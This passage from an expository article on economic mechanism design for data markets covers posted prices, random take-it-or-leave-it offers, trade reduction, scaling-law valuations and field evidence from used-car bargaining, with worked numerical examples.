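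When data can be copied for many buyers, no fixed share of the gains from trade is guaranteed. If preparing the records costs more per firm than any access fee can raise, as in the earlier example with a cost of 3/8, Norman's theorem implies that the share achieved goes to zero as the number of firms grows, even if the platform knows the priors and the hospital's exact cost. Fan and colleagues' claim is therefore false for one firm and one hospital trading a whole dataset under known priors, but true for one dataset with many buyers and a high enough preparation cost.

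### Posted prices

A posted price needs little computation, and nobody can manipulate it. Hagerty and Rogerson showed in 1987 that, under some conditions, a platform must use a posted price or an equivalent rule if it wants trading to be dominant-strategy truthful, never leave a party worse off and balance the budget exactly for every pair of reports. The platform may draw the price at random. As Liu and colleagues summarise the theorem, it covers three broad classes of trading rules.

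When both valuations are uniform between 0 and 1, the best price is 1/2. Both sides accept it a quarter of the time, and the average gain when they trade is 1/2, so the expected gain from trade is 1/8. That is three quarters of the first best and eight ninths of the second best.

McAfee proved a more general guarantee. If the median firm's value is above the median hospital's cost, any price $p$ between the two medians keeps at least half of the first-best gains. The gain $v - c$ is at most $(v-p)^+ + (p-c)^+$, the firm's gain at that price plus the hospital's. Each side accepts the price with probability at least 1/2, whatever the other side does, so each part of the gain is kept with at least that probability.

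A data platform can expect to meet McAfee's condition if it attracts firms with a serious use for the data and hospitals that have already prepared theirs. The gain from trade is also often larger than the guarantee. If values are uniform from 4 to 12 and costs are uniform from 0 to 6, every hospital and three quarters of the firms will trade at a price of 6, and the average gain is 4.5, about 90% of the first best.

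Without some such condition, even the best posted price can perform very poorly. Suppose a firm's value is at least $b$ with probability $e^{-b}$, and the hospital's cost is at most $c$ with probability $e^{-(12-c)}$, for $b$ and $c$ between 0 and 12. Every price from 0 to 12 then has the same probability, $e^{-12}$, of lying between the cost and the value. The first-best gains are 12 times that probability.

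A posted price leads to trade only when the firm's value for the records is above the price and the hospital's cost is below it. A firm that accepts values the records at 1 more than the price on average, or slightly less when the price is near the maximum valuation, and the cost to a hospital that accepts is about 1 below the price on average. The average gain per trade is therefore just under 2, and a posted price achieves less than a sixth of the first-best gains. If valuations range up to 100 instead of 12, it achieves less than 2%.

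Fan and colleagues' claim is therefore true even for a single indivisible dataset with known priors, if honesty must be a dominant strategy and the budget must balance exactly for every pair of reports. It is false if the platform requires only Bayesian truthfulness or balance on average.

Posted prices do much better when measured by welfare. The best posted price always keeps at least 73.8% of the welfare, according to a 2026 result that Liu and colleagues cite.

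### Take-it-or-leave-it offers

A platform can also toss a coin and let the winner name one price, which the other side accepts or refuses. In the running case, with both valuations uniform from 0 to 12, a hospital with a cost of 2 asks for 7 if it wins, and a firm with a value of 10 accepts. If the firm wins, it offers 5 and the hospital accepts. The firm pays the hospital directly, and neither can lose. The party making the offer uses its beliefs about the other to choose the best price, so the rule is Bayesian truthful.

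With uniform valuations, these random offers keep three quarters of the first-best gains, the same share as the best posted price. In the market where a posted price keeps less than a sixth, the hospital does best to ask for 1 more than its cost, up to a maximum of 12, so nearly every trade with a gain of at least 1 goes through. This keeps about 73% of the first-best gains. The hospital's price works better than a fixed posted price because it changes with the hospital's cost.

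*The Power of Simple Mechanisms* proves that random offers always keep at least $1/e$ of the first-best gains, or about 37%. The proof ranks firms from highest value to lowest and hospitals from lowest cost to highest, so the pairs that should trade fill a region around the best ranks. It then shrinks this region by a total factor of $e$, split at random between the two sides. The boundaries of the smaller region correspond to prices that one side could offer the other, and the average profit from those prices is exactly $1/e$ of the first-best gains. A party that chooses its own best offer earns at least as much.

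Random offers also keep at least half of the second-best gains. Since the second best is provably at least half of the first best, this guarantees only 25% of the first-best gains. The direct proof gives a considerably stronger guarantee.

For markets with many buyers and sellers and arbitrary restrictions on which trades can happen together, 37% is the exact worst case. For one buyer and one seller, researchers have so far narrowed the worst case to between 36.8% and 43.7%. *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (Shang and Chen, 2026) describes how examples since 2021 have lowered the upper limit. Cai, Gupta, Li and Mehta used an evolutionary search guided by AI to find one that kept 48.2%, an example by Jo kept 46.0%, and Shang and Chen's own example keeps 43.7%.

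The example starts with a distribution of costs in which some hospitals have a cost of exactly zero. That group is replaced with a smaller copy of the whole distribution, whose own lowest-cost group is replaced in turn. Each layer adds a loss at its own scale, and the accumulated losses bring random offers below half. The second best, which is the best available rule, never falls below half, so random offers are strictly worse in such markets.

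Like the second-best rule, random offers also have a dominant-strategy truthful version that balances the budget only on average.

### Dropping the least valuable trade

When many buyers and sellers trade interchangeable goods, a platform can give up one trade and use that buyer's and seller's valuations to set the prices for the others. McAfee proposed this method, known as trade reduction, in 1992.

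Suppose three hospitals hold equivalent records at costs of 2, 4 and 6, and three firms value one exclusive set at 10, 9 and 7. Making all three worthwhile trades would yield a total gain of 14. The platform cancels the trade between the firm with a value of 7 and the hospital with a cost of 6. It charges the other two firms 7 each, pays the other two hospitals 6 each, and keeps the remaining 2. No trader can change its own price. The total gain, including the platform's 2, is 13, or 93% of the maximum.

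*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* calls this rule the best-known way around the impossibility, because it loses at most one trade, the one with the smallest gain. If the efficient plan has $\ell$ trades, the rule keeps at least a fraction $1 - 1/\ell$ of the gains from trade. It needs no prior, which is consistent with the theorem of Dütting and colleagues because the guaranteed fraction is zero when $\ell = 1$.

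With one firm and one unique archive, the least valuable trade is the only trade, and cancelling it loses the whole gain of 8.

The method also stops working on the buyers' side when data can be copied, because firms do not compete for copies and there is no excluded bid to set a price. The platform could create one by limiting the number of copies. Suppose again that three firms value the records at 4 each and the hospital's cost of preparing them is 6. If the platform sells only two copies, the excluded firm's bid sets a price of 4 and the sale raises 8. The platform can offer this money to the hospital, which accepts because it covers the cost.

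Everybody reports honestly and the budget balances, but the total gain is 2 instead of 6. The platform has refused a copy to a firm that values the data as much as the others do, even though the copy would cost nothing to make. In an ordinary market the cancelled trade is worth little, but here it is worth two thirds of the gains.

### When value follows a scaling law

The quantity of data can also vary, as it does in Fan and colleagues' model. In one important case, simple offers then work better than they do for an indivisible good. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Selling Data as a Digital Good with Scaling Valuations*, assume that $q$ units of data are worth $vq^\alpha$ to the firm, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and cost the hospital $cq$. They take this form from the scaling laws of machine learning, in which a model's performance improves at a diminishing rate as its training data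 grows.

One party offers a menu of quantities and payments, and the other chooses from it. Li and colleagues prove that if the firm makes the offer, trade achieves at least $\alpha^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$ of the first-best gains, which is never less than $1/e$. If the hospital makes the offer, the guaranteed share is $\alpha^{1/(1-\alpha)}$.

| Exponent $\alpha$ | Guarantee if the firm makes the offer | Guarantee if the hospital makes the offer |
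|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 67% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 39% | 35% |

For an indivisible good, letting only one side make offers does not guarantee a fixed share of the first-best gains, so the platform has to mix offers from both sides. For data, offers from one side are enough because the scaling law makes the first-best gains the product of a term that depends only on the firm's values and a term that depends only on the hospital's costs. When the firm makes the offer, its lack of information about the hospital affects only the second term.

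Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, the firm's $v$ is 10 and the hospital's cost is 2 per unit. The efficient quantity is 6.25 units, for a gain of 12.5. If the probability that the hospital's cost is at most $c$ is $(c/12)^2$, its virtual cost is 3, and the firm buys only 2.78 units. The gain is still 11.1, or 89% of the first best, because the units not traded are the least valuable ones.

Li and colleagues' result therefore refutes the claim that efficiency can be arbitrarily poor when one firm trades with one hospital under this model. The model assumes that everyone knows $\alpha$ and that the cost is proportional to quantity from the first record onwards, so some trade is always worthwhile. The proof would again fail if there were a fixed cost, such as a legal review.

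Li and colleagues also consider a profit-maximising seller with a known cost who sells copies of the same data to many firms, which arrive one at a time. They compare its profit with that of a seller that knows all the firms' values before producing anything. If the seller produces only as much data as each new firm justifies alone, its share of this benchmark profit can shrink towards zero as the number of firms grows. A fixed production plan can do just as badly. Producing part of the data in advance and adding more when a high-value firm arrives guarantees a constant share, which is a sixth when $\alpha$ is 0.5.

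### Evidence from used cars

All these guarantees describe rules that a platform could impose. In *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, Larsen (2021) measures how much trade people save when they haggle instead. He studied wholesale auctions where dealers buy used cars. If the highest bid is below the seller's secret reserve price, the seller and the highest bidder bargain through alternating offers.

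Larsen used data on more than a quarter of a million cars to estimate the range of buyers' and sellers' valuations. He found that the buyer valued the car more than the seller did in more than half of the failed negotiations. These missed trades lost between 12% and 23% of the available gains, so real bargaining captured 77% to 88%. That is close to the 84% that the best possible rule captures when valuations are uniform.

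The buyers and sellers in these auctions were professionals who trade similar cars every week, so they had a good idea of what the other side might accept. A hospital selling its archive for the first time has no such experience, and neither does its buyer. Each car also goes to only one buyer, so Larsen's figures do not account for the cost of preparing a dataset that many firms will share.
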